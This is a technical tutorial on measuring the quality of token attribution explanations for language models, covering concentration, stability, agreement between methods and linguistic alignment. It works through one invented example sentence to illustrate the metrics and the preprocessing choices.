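# How to measure the quality of token attribution explanations: concentration, stability, agreement between methods and linguistic alignment

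## Token attributions and the four properties measured

A token attribution explains one output of a language model by giving each input token a number, called an attribution score, for how much it contributed to that output. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one unit. "Attribution" here does not mean crediting sources or tracing an output back to training data. Developers use the scores to find out why a model made a mistake, and a content moderator might use them to see which words made a filter flag a post.

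The correct attribution scores for a real model are unknown, so researchers judge attributions largely by properties they can compute. Four of these are concentration, stability, agreement between methods and alignment with linguistic structure.

### What an attribution explains

An attribution explains one number that the model computes. For a classifier, this is the probability of a class or the raw score (the logit) behind that probability. Suppose a sentiment classifier predicts *positive* for "The acting was superb but the plot dragged". In a signed attribution for *positive*, a score above zero means the word pushed the prediction towards *positive*, and a score below zero means it pushed the prediction away from *positive*. An attribution for the probability of *negative* would give different scores for the same model and sentence.

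Generative models compute a probability for every possible next token rather than for a fixed set of classes, and attributions usually explain the probability of the token the model produced. Explaining a whole response takes more work because it consists of many such choices. *Grad-ELLM*, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), computes scores for the next-token logit at each step and then combines them across steps. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) treats the response as a single event and multiplies its next-token probabilities to get the probability of the entire response. A prompt token's score is the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability with that token in place, divided by the weighted average of its probabilities with each vocabulary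 token in that position, where the weights reflect how well each token fits the rest of the prompt.

### How the methods compute scores

The methods define a token's contribution differently. Gradient methods use calculus to find how the output depends on the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. Perturbation methods remove or replace tokens and record how the output changes.

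The vanilla gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to the embedding, so it measures how fast the output would change if the embedding moved a little. The derivative has one value for each coordinate of the embedding, and the researcher must reduce these values to one number per token, for instance by taking the length of the vector. The method takes little compute, since one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for all tokens.

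Gradient × input multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the embedding and adds up the products. The sum is a rough estimate of how much the output would change if the embedding were set to zero. The estimate is exact only for a linear model.

The gradient and gradient × input both understate an input's effect where the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a one-input model, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, and the input is responsible for all of that rise. But the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, so both methods give only 0.034. A classifier that already assigns a very high probability to *positive* can behave in the same way, with small gradients on the words that raised the probability.

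Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information (for text, often embeddings of all zeros). The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, averages the gradient over all the points on the way, and multiplies that average by the distance covered:

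$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \bar{g}_i \, (x_i - x'_i)$$

Here $i$ is one coordinate of the input and $\bar{g}_i$ is the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to that coordinate, averaged along the line. A token's score is usually the sum over its coordinates. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the real input and for the baseline. In the one-input example, integrated gradients recover the full 0.993. The method takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation, and its result depends on the baseline.

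Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, is the simplest perturbation method. It removes one token, runs the model again and takes the drop in the output as that token's score. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied it to sentiment models, using the probability of the correct label as the output. Some words had negative scores, meaning that removing them improved the prediction. One of the most negative scores, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in a review that annotators had labelled negative: "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing the word helped the model reach the right label. Because leave-one-out removes only one token at a time, it can miss redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either would be enough for the prediction, removing one may change very little.

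LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks random sets of tokens in many copies of the input and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model, typically linear, to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of this simple model are the token scores.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If tokens are added to an empty input one at a time, a token's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens. There are 256 subsets for eight tokens and more than a million for twenty, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the average.

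Attention-based methods compute scores from the model's attention weights. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Some researchers use these weights directly as scores. Others use attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through the layers to trace the mixing back to the input tokens. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction at all.

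### The worked sentence

The following sections use the review above as the example for every measure. Each of its eight words counts as one token, and the predicted class is *positive*. G holds scores from a gradient method, and P holds scores from a perturbation method. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Token | G (gradient) | P (perturbation) |
|---|---:|---:|
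| The | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| acting | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| was | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| superb | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| but | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| the | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| plot | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| dragged | −0.15 | −0.26 |

In each column the magnitudes (the scores without their signs) sum to 1. Both columns look reasonable, because "superb" suggests a positive review, "dragged" suggests a negative one, and "but" introduces the complaint. A reader might well prefer P because it gives "but" more weight, or G because it scores "superb" as clearly positive, but neither preference is evidence about what the classifier did.

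### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, established the field's standard terms for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They warn that an explanation can have either one without the other, and that plausible but unfaithful explanations may do the most harm. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but wrong account of the model's reasons.

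They also argue that checking whether explanations help people does not test faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its answer.

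The most common direct tests of faithfulness therefore leave people out and use the model itself. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, defines two of them. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full input, and let $r$ be the top-k set, the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

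Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the top tokens are removed. A large drop is good because it means the prediction depended on them. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top tokens remain, so a lower score is better, despite the name. With $k = 1$ and the scores in G, the first test deletes "superb" from the review and the second gives the classifier only "superb". Since the result depends on $k$, *ERASER* also averages over several values of $k$, from 1% to 50% of the tokens, and reports the same figures for random scores as a baseline.

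Its results on movie reviews show that faithfulness and plausibility can favor different methods. The classifier was built on BERT, an early transformer language model. LIME had the best comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, at 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. But attention was best at ranking the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, with 0.417 out of a perfect 1. LIME reached only 0.280 on that measure, barely above the 0.259 of random scores.

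Researchers still use both tests on much newer models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies them, under the names "disruption" and "recovery", to models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. It replaces the embeddings of the chosen tokens with zeros and tracks the probability of the correct next token.

Definitions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency vary, so readers comparing two papers need to check them. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses counts of predictions instead of probabilities. It defines comprehensiveness as the share of cases in which the predicted class changes after the top tokens are removed, and sufficiency as the share in which the class stays the same when only those tokens remain. High sufficiency is therefore good under this definition.

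Both tests have a deeper weakness, in that an input with parts missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. Few reviewers would write "The acting was but the plot dragged", for example. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out this problem for images. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats comprehensiveness and sufficiency as specific diagnostic tests to consider alongside other properties of the explanation.

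### Why researchers measure properties of the scores

None of this would be necessary if we had a list of correct scores, because we could compare G and P with the list and keep the closer one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. An attribution has to match the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on the wrong ones. If the classifier had learned that reviews with the word "acting" tend to be favourable, a high score on "acting" would be correct, even if it looked odd.

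People cannot write this list because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Researchers also cannot use the output of a respected method as the standard, because respected methods divide credit by different rules. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the first input with the entire output because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one of them "somewhat subjective".

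There are exceptions, such as planting a known cue in the training data and checking whether an attribution finds it, but these need a specially prepared model. For ordinary models, researchers rely on what they can compute. A review by Dembinsky and colleagues, cited by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, found more than 400 metrics for explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare the situation to judging a clustering of data without knowing the true groups, where one can check that the clusters are tidy but not that they are correct.

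The four properties in this report are of that kind. Concentration is how much of the total score falls on a few tokens. The main argument for concentrated explanations is that readers can take in three highlighted words more easily than eight faintly shaded ones, although the model may have used all eight.

Stability is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly, the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) changes, or the analysis is run again. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations of faithfulness assume that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons about them similarly. If that assumption holds, very different explanations for two nearly identical reviews that receive similar predictions cannot both be faithful. Stability tests are better for catching bad attributions than for confirming good ones, because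 a method that always gave the first word all the credit would be perfectly stable.

Inter-method agreement is how similar two methods' scores are for the same model, input and output. It shows whether the explanation would have been different if the analyst had picked another method. For the worked sentence, this means comparing G with P.

Linguistic alignment is the degree to which high scores fall on words or phrases that are relevant under a linguistic standard. That standard may come from grammar, such as the subject that determines a verb's form, or from the words that annotators highlighted as justifying a label. Of the four properties, this one is closest to plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness at all, because such labels reflect what people think the model should have done.

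## Preparing the scores and comparing two sets of them

An attribution method's raw output is seldom as tidy as the two columns of the worked sentence. Researchers have to pick the output to explain, reduce hundreds of values per token to one, and decide how to handle signs, word pieces and the extra tokens that models add to their input. Papers tend to leave these steps to an appendix, yet some of them change a result more than switching attribution methods does.

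### Which output the scores explain

Most studies explain the score of the class the model predicted. An alternative is to explain the loss, the error that training minimises, which depends on the correct label. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tried both on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They computed attribution scores for English sentences and their translations into four languages, then measured the rank correlation between the scores of matching words. For leave-one-out, the correlation rose from 0.148 to 0.205 when they explained the loss instead of the predicted class. But on a second dataset, the same switch made leave-one-out worse at finding the words annotators had highlighted. Its mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, fell from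 0.547 to 0.476.

The choice between logit and probability matters for some methods only. In a two-class model the probability is $p = \sigma(f)$, where $f$ is the logit and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every token, so it cannot change the order or relative size of vanilla gradients. Integrated gradients averages gradients over many points between the baseline and the input. The factor varies across these points, so it can change the ranking of tokens.

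Bastings, Ebert and colleagues saw this pattern in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), where they planted made-up tokens that determined the label and checked whether each method ranked them on top. On a BERT classifier for toxic comments, integrated gradients (with the embedding of BERT's mask token as the baseline) found a single planted token 69% of the time with logits and 28% with probabilities. The choice between logits and probabilities made little difference for the other gradient methods.

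With language models, the analyst also has to choose which token to explain. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains the actual next word of a story, because the human participants heard that word, even where the model would have predicted another. It uses the word's logit for three gradient methods and its probability for erasure, so a difference between erasure and the gradient methods could come partly from the different targets. Other studies, such as *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), explain the difference between the scores of two candidate tokens.

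### From embedding coordinates to one number

Summing or averaging a token's gradient values over its embedding coordinates lets positive and negative values cancel. Taking a norm prevents this. For example, if an embedding has two coordinates with gradient values 3 and −3, the sum is 0, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) is 6, and the L2 norm (the length of the vector) is about 4.2.

Choosing the L2 norm instead of the mean can change the results greatly. In Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, it raised the correlation for gradient × input from 0.059 to 0.720, which moved the method from near the bottom of the 13 configurations to the top. However, I would not read the whole increase as a gain in faithfulness.

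Zaman and Belinkov also tested layer activation, which uses a token's internal values in the model but not the model's prediction. It reached 0.697 with the same norm, which suggests that scores can match across translations without explaining anything about the output.

Bastings and colleagues provide better evidence, because they planted tokens and so knew the right answer. On BERT, vanilla gradients ranked a single planted token first 99% of the time when reduced with a norm, but roughly 40% of the time with the mean. Gradient × input, which sums over coordinates, found the token every time on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, but between 29% and 59% of the time on BERT, depending on the dataset. The best reduction therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

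### Signed scores or magnitudes

A norm is never negative, so an analyst can compare it fairly only with the magnitudes of another method's scores. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" has the highest score under the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest under gradient × input and LIME. A low signed score can mean that the token pushes strongly against the label, and a ranking by magnitude would place such a token near the top.

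In the worked sentence, "dragged" ranks second by magnitude but last by signed score in both G and P. The three highest signed scores belong to "superb", "acting" and "the" in G, and to "superb", "acting" and "was" in P. Magnitudes are suited to finding which words mattered, and signed scores to finding which words supported *positive*.

Some pipelines clip negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. In the worked sentence, this raises the share of "superb" from 0.60 to 0.79 in G and from 0.30 to 0.64 in P. Any measure of concentration would also rise, although the classifier has not changed. Clipping also leaves "but", "plot" and "dragged" tied at zero, so a rank measure needs a rule for ties.

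### Word pieces and special tokens

Many models split rarer words into pieces and score each piece separately. Suppose a tokenizer split "dragged" into "drag" and "ged", with G scores of −0.09 and −0.06. There are three common ways to merge them:

| Rule | Magnitude for "dragged" | Rank in G |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum of the pieces | 0.150 | 2 |
| Largest piece | 0.090 | 3 |
| Mean of the pieces | 0.075 | 3 |

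Under the last two rules, "acting", at 0.10, ranks above "dragged" and enters the top two. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses the sum, which preserves the total of the SHAP values but tends to favour words with many pieces. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, and *DocXEval* (2026) divides the sum by the number of pieces. Without merging, two methods that highlight different pieces of the same word count as disagreeing.

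Merging fine-grained scores into words may be less reliable than treating words as units from the start. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that agreement stayed at or below 0.6 on word-based tasks after merging, while perturbing whole words gave much more reliable scores. The models took audio as input, so the size of the effect may differ for text.

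Models also add their own tokens, such as markers for the start and end of the input. Bastings and colleagues never masked these tokens in LIME, whereas a gradient method scores them like any other token. If the end marker had a magnitude of 0.25 in G, including it would lower the share of "superb" from 0.60 to 0.48. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out punctuation and formatting tokens to reduce noise. This is reasonable for a readable explanation, but it would hide a model's reliance on formatting.

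### Normalisation

Dividing all scores by a positive constant, such as the sum of their magnitudes, makes shares comparable between inputs and does not change their ranks. Min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, is riskier with signed scores. In G, it would give "dragged" a score of 0, as if the word had no influence.

The scale of the scores matters most when a later step uses them without rescaling. *Soft-NS*, a faithfulness measure, treats each score as the probability of keeping that token and checks how well the model's output is preserved. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* tested it on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores looked more faithful only because they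 were larger. The paper proposes raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. With this correction, random scores came last on the same reviews.

### Combining scores over generated text

There are several ways to compute a single set of prompt scores for a generated response. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* sums the log probabilities of the output tokens and explains the total. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) averages the log probabilities instead. For one response, these targets differ only by a constant factor, but raw scores from the sum tend to grow with the length of the response.

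*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes scores for the chosen token's logit at each step and averages them. With gradient × input, summing the per-step scores for log probabilities gives the same result as explaining the summed log probability, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With gradient norms, the two results differ because gradients from different steps can cancel when they are summed before taking the norm.

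When a model returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues perturb the prompt and measure how similar the new response is to the original. Some of their similarity measures gave explanations close to those based on log probabilities.

All these approaches can miss the influence that prompt tokens have on later output through earlier generated tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this by also scoring the earlier generated tokens at each step. The method sets negative scores to zero, rescales each step's scores to sum to 1, and passes the generated tokens' scores back to the prompt tokens.

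Take a prompt with two tokens, A and B, and a response with an intermediate token followed by an answer. The intermediate token owes 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. The answer owes 0.1 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.6 to the intermediate token. Direct scores for the answer make B three times as important as A. Passing the credit back reverses the order:

$$A: 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64 \qquad B: 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$$

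On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, Walker and Ewetz report average faithfulness gains of up to 40% over adding up direct scores. They present the graph as a simplified account of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

### Comparing values and ranks

Once two sets of scores cover the same tokens, the analyst can compare their values, their ranks or only their top tokens. Cosine similarity compares values. For scores $g_i$ and $p_i$ it is

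$$\cos(g,p) = \frac{\sum_i g_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each set's mean from its scores. Both have a maximum of 1. For G and P, the cosine is 0.827 with or without signs, because each word has the same sign under both methods. The Pearson correlation is 0.748 for magnitudes and 0.880 for signed scores. Large scores dominate both measures. In the cosine for G and P, "superb" alone contributes 0.180 of the numerator's 0.240.

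Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Ranked by magnitude, the words stand as follows:

| Token | Rank in G | Rank in P | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| superb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dragged | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| acting | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| plot | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| but | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| the | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| was | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| The | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. Without ties it reduces to a formula in the rank differences $d_i$ and the number of tokens $n$:

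$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{8 \times 63} = 0.857$$

Kendall's tau is based on how two methods order every pair of tokens. A pair is concordant if both methods rank the same token higher, and discordant if they do not. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the 28 pairs here, 24 are concordant and 4 are discordant, so tau is 20/28, or 0.714. If we rank the tokens by signed score instead, only 3 pairs are discordant and tau is 0.786.

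Two of the four discordant magnitude pairs are "the" with "was" and "the" with "The". None of these words scores above 0.04 in either column. If P's scores for these three words were rearranged to match G's order, tau would rise from 0.714 to 0.857, but the cosine would rise only from 0.827 to 0.828. Rank correlation over all tokens is therefore sensitive to noise among words that hardly matter, and long inputs contain many such words.

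*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows this problem in real explanations. In one film-review example, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" and the heatmaps looked much alike, but the average tau between methods was 0.01. Using Spearman or Pearson instead did not help much, as both gave similar results across the paper's experiments.

### Choosing how many top tokens to compare

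Top-k overlap avoids the noise by discarding low-ranked tokens. It is the number of tokens that two top-k sets share, divided by $k$. The top three tokens by magnitude are "superb", "dragged" and "acting" in G, and "superb", "dragged" and "but" in P, so the overlap is 2/3. The result depends heavily on $k$. The overlap is 1 at $k=2$, 3/4 at $k=4$ and 1 again at $k=5$. At $k=8$ it has to be 1, because both sets contain the whole sentence. Stricter versions also require matching ranks or signs, and any version needs a comparison with the score expected by chance.

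Researchers have often fixed $k$ at a small number such as 1, 5 or 10. A fixed $k$ covers most of a short sentence and very little of a long one, which inflates overlap on short inputs. Other researchers set $k$ to a share of the length, such as 10% of the tokens. This assumes that longer texts contain more important words, which is false for a long review with one decisive phrase.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) sets $k$ from the scores. The rule keeps a token if the token's score is higher than both immediate neighbours' scores and above the input's average. The neighbour condition is meant to keep one token per highlighted region, so that a phrase such as "a man in a suit" does not take up several of the $k$ places.

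They tested the rule on a small BERT-style model for natural language inference. For gradient × input, the rule raised agreement with other methods by 0.10 compared with a fixed $k$ of 1, but by only 0.02 compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, the average number of words that annotators had highlighted. The rule is therefore mainly useful for data without human highlights, where nobody knows a sensible fixed value.

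The original threshold works poorly when some scores are negative. In P, the average signed score is −0.0075, so the second "the", at 0.02, passes the threshold. It also counts as a peak because its neighbours, "but" and "plot", have negative scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) therefore tries other thresholds, including the average of the positive scores alone. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation of the resulting $k$, for comparison with a human average of 4±3.

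| Method | Threshold: mean of all scores | Threshold: mean of positive scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Partition SHAP | 4.54±1.73 | 3.34±1.33 |
| LIME | 5.34±2.35 | 3.56±1.56 |
| Vanilla gradient | 4.58±1.68 | 4.58±1.68 |
| Gradient × input | 6.83±2.59 | 3.51±1.56 |
| Integrated gradients, without multiplying by the input | 7.30±2.63 | 3.47±1.60 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 5.68±2.37 | 3.83±1.69 |

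The methods agree much more under the new threshold, which Kamp and colleagues recommend. Under the old one, the version of integrated gradients without multiplication agreed less with every other method than with a shuffled copy of its own scores. Under the new one, no method agreed less with the others than with its own shuffled copy, though several agreed only equally.

In the worked sentence, where the average magnitude is 0.125, the dynamic rule selects "superb" and "dragged" in both G and P. (As the last word, "dragged" has to exceed only one neighbour.) The overlap is 1, compared with 2/3 for a fixed $k$ of 3. However, P gives "but" a magnitude of 0.20, well above the average, and the rule drops it only because "superb" next to it scores 0.30. The two words have different functions in the review, and G and P differ more on "but" than on any other word except "superb".

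## Measuring how concentrated the scores are

Kamp and colleagues' dynamic rule separates the important tokens from the rest. A measure of concentration instead summarizes all the scores in one number, without a cutoff. Papers also use the terms sparsity and compactness for concentration, and complexity for its opposite.

### Shares and entropy

Most measures start from each token's share of the total magnitude, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, call its fractional contribution. For scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the share of token $i$ is

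$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

The simplest measure adds up the shares of the top $k$ tokens. In the worked sentence, "superb" has 0.60 of the total in G and 0.30 in P, and the top three words together have 0.85 in G and 0.76 in P. These figures are easy to explain, but they depend on $k$ and don't show how the remainder is split among the other tokens.

Bhatt and colleagues use the entropy of the shares instead:

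$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A token with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 if one token has the entire total, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ if all $n$ tokens have equal shares. Lower values mean more concentrated scores. Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. G has an entropy of 1.33 nats, and P has 1.73. Medium-sized shares have a large effect on entropy. In G, "dragged" contributes 0.28 to the sum and "superb" 0.31, although "superb" has four times the share.

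Most people find entropy in nats hard to interpret, but $e^H$ is easier to understand. It is the effective number of tokens, meaning the number of tokens with equal shares that would give the same entropy. G has 3.8 effective tokens out of eight, and P has 5.7.

The maximum entropy grows with the length of the input. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes the same effect for the number of columns in a table. Dividing $H$ by $\ln n$ gives normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1 at any length. It is 0.64 for G and 0.83 for P.

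Averaging several explanations tends to raise entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features, where one method's scores are (−1, 0) and another's are (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features. The same happens when an analyst averages scores over the steps of a generated response. If each output token depends on a different prompt token, and only on that one, the averaged scores look diffuse even though the scores at every step are perfectly concentrated.

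### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally people share wealth. Applied to attributions, it measures how unequally tokens share the total magnitude. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the formula that most attribution papers follow. With the magnitudes sorted from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, it is

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}\right)$$

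The bracket gives the smallest score the largest weight. For G, the weights run from 7.5/8 for "The" down to 0.5/8 for "superb", and the weighted shares add up to 0.1875. The Gini index is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625. Equal shares give 0, and higher values mean more concentrated scores.

| Measure | G | P | More concentrated if |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Share of the top token | 0.60 | 0.30 | higher |
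| Share of the top three tokens | 0.85 | 0.76 | higher |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.33 | 1.73 | lower |
| Normalised entropy | 0.64 | 0.83 | lower |
| Effective number of tokens | 3.8 | 5.7 | lower |
| Gini index | 0.625 | 0.45 | higher |

Hurley and Rickard worked in signal processing, where researchers had dozens of sparsity measures to choose from. They tested fifteen common ones against six criteria, most of them named after stories about wealth. The table applies each criterion to the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 5, which have a Gini index of 0.472.

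| Criterion | Change to the numbers | Concentration should | New Gini index |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Robin Hood | Take 1 from the largest and give it to a small one: 0, 2, 3, 4 | fall | 0.361 |
| Scaling | Double everything: 0, 2, 6, 10 | stay the same | 0.472 |
| Rising Tide | Add 1 to everything: 1, 2, 4, 6 | fall | 0.327 |
| Cloning | Add a copy of the whole list: 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | stay the same | 0.472 |
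| Bill Gates | Make the largest much larger: 0, 1, 3, 20 | rise | 0.646 |
| Babies | Add members with nothing: 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | rise | 0.648 |

Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the magnitudes with the vector's Euclidean length, came second, failing only Cloning. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is a debatable requirement for some applications.

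Their list also includes two measures based on Shannon entropy, and both failed every criterion. Bhatt and colleagues use a different entropy formula, which meets four of the criteria. It fails Cloning because copying all the scores in G raises the entropy by $\ln 2$ and doubles the effective number of tokens from 3.8 to 7.6, and it fails Babies because adding zeros changes neither value.

For token attributions, I think both "failures" are defensible. A review with twice as many decisive words gives the reader twice as much to take in, and adding words that had no influence does not make the decisive ones easier to read. The effective number of tokens measures how many tokens matter, whereas Hurley and Rickard wrote their criteria for measures of how unequal the tokens are, such as the Gini index.

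### Effective complexity

Entropy and the Gini index are calculations on the scores alone, so an analyst can compute them without access to the model. Effective complexity also requires running the model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define it as the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the prediction nearly unchanged while all the other features vary:

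$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{top }k}, X_{\text{rest}})\big)\right] < \varepsilon\right\}$$

Here $x_{\text{top }k}$ is the $k$ tokens whose scores have the largest magnitudes, $X_{\text{rest}}$ is a set of random replacements for the other tokens, $\ell$ measures how much the output changes, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The analyst keeps the top token, samples many replacements for the rest and averages $\ell$. If the average exceeds $\varepsilon$, the analyst keeps the next token as well and repeats the test.

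Effective complexity can reverse a ranking based on entropy. Suppose the classifier's output stays within the tolerance only if both "superb" and "but" remain. The word "but" ranks fifth in G and third in P, so the effective complexity is 5 for G and 3 for P. P is better on this measure, although its scores are more spread out. If "superb" alone were enough, both would have an effective complexity of 1.

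Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez value a low figure because it lets people ignore features whose effect is small, though ignoring them loses some accuracy. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a review of how researchers define such properties, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) add that the tolerance protects faithfulness, because a method cannot get a low figure by leaving out tokens that the prediction needs.

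However, a high figure can mean either that the prediction depends on many tokens or that the method ranked the few necessary ones badly. Comparing methods on the same model and input separates the two, because the prediction then depends on the same tokens for every method.

The choice of replacement words also affects the result. If the analyst samples them independently, the altered review may be gibberish. If the analyst samples words that fit the kept ones, keeping "superb" will tend to produce other words of praise. These help keep the prediction positive, so "superb" would look more sufficient than it is.

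### Effects of length and scale

Suppose the review had eight more words, each with a score of zero. The Gini index of G would rise from 0.625 to 0.8125, and normalised entropy would fall from 0.64 to 0.48. Both changes suggest a more concentrated explanation, although the original eight words' scores are the same. Plain entropy would stay at 1.33 and the effective number of tokens at 3.8. Such zeros can come from padding tokens or from clipping negative scores.

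Real methods more often give unimportant words small scores than zeros, and then length has the opposite effect. If a hundred more words each had a magnitude of 0.01 before normalisation, they would together hold half of the new total. The effective number of tokens would rise from 3.8 to 39, because entropy adds up all their small shares even though no added word outranks any of the original eight. The Gini index would fall to 0.45.

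The maximum value of the Gini index also depends on the number of scores. Hurley and Rickard describe the index as running from 0 to 1, but for $N$ scores their formula cannot exceed $1 - 1/N$. If one word had the entire total, the index would be 0.875 for eight words and 0.99 for a hundred.

Tokenizers cause a similar problem. If a tokenizer split "superb" into two pieces with scores of 0.30 each, G would have 5.7 effective tokens, about as many as P has with the word intact. When comparing two models with different tokenizers, an analyst should merge the pieces into words before measuring concentration.

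Nonlinear rescaling of the scores can change every measure except effective complexity, although dividing all scores by a constant has no effect. For example, squaring the scores in G keeps every token's rank by magnitude but raises the share of "superb" from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowers the effective number of tokens from 3.8 to 1.5. Squaring only the scores in P would reverse the comparison, making P slightly more concentrated than the original G on both measures, with 3.7 effective tokens and a Gini index of 0.636.

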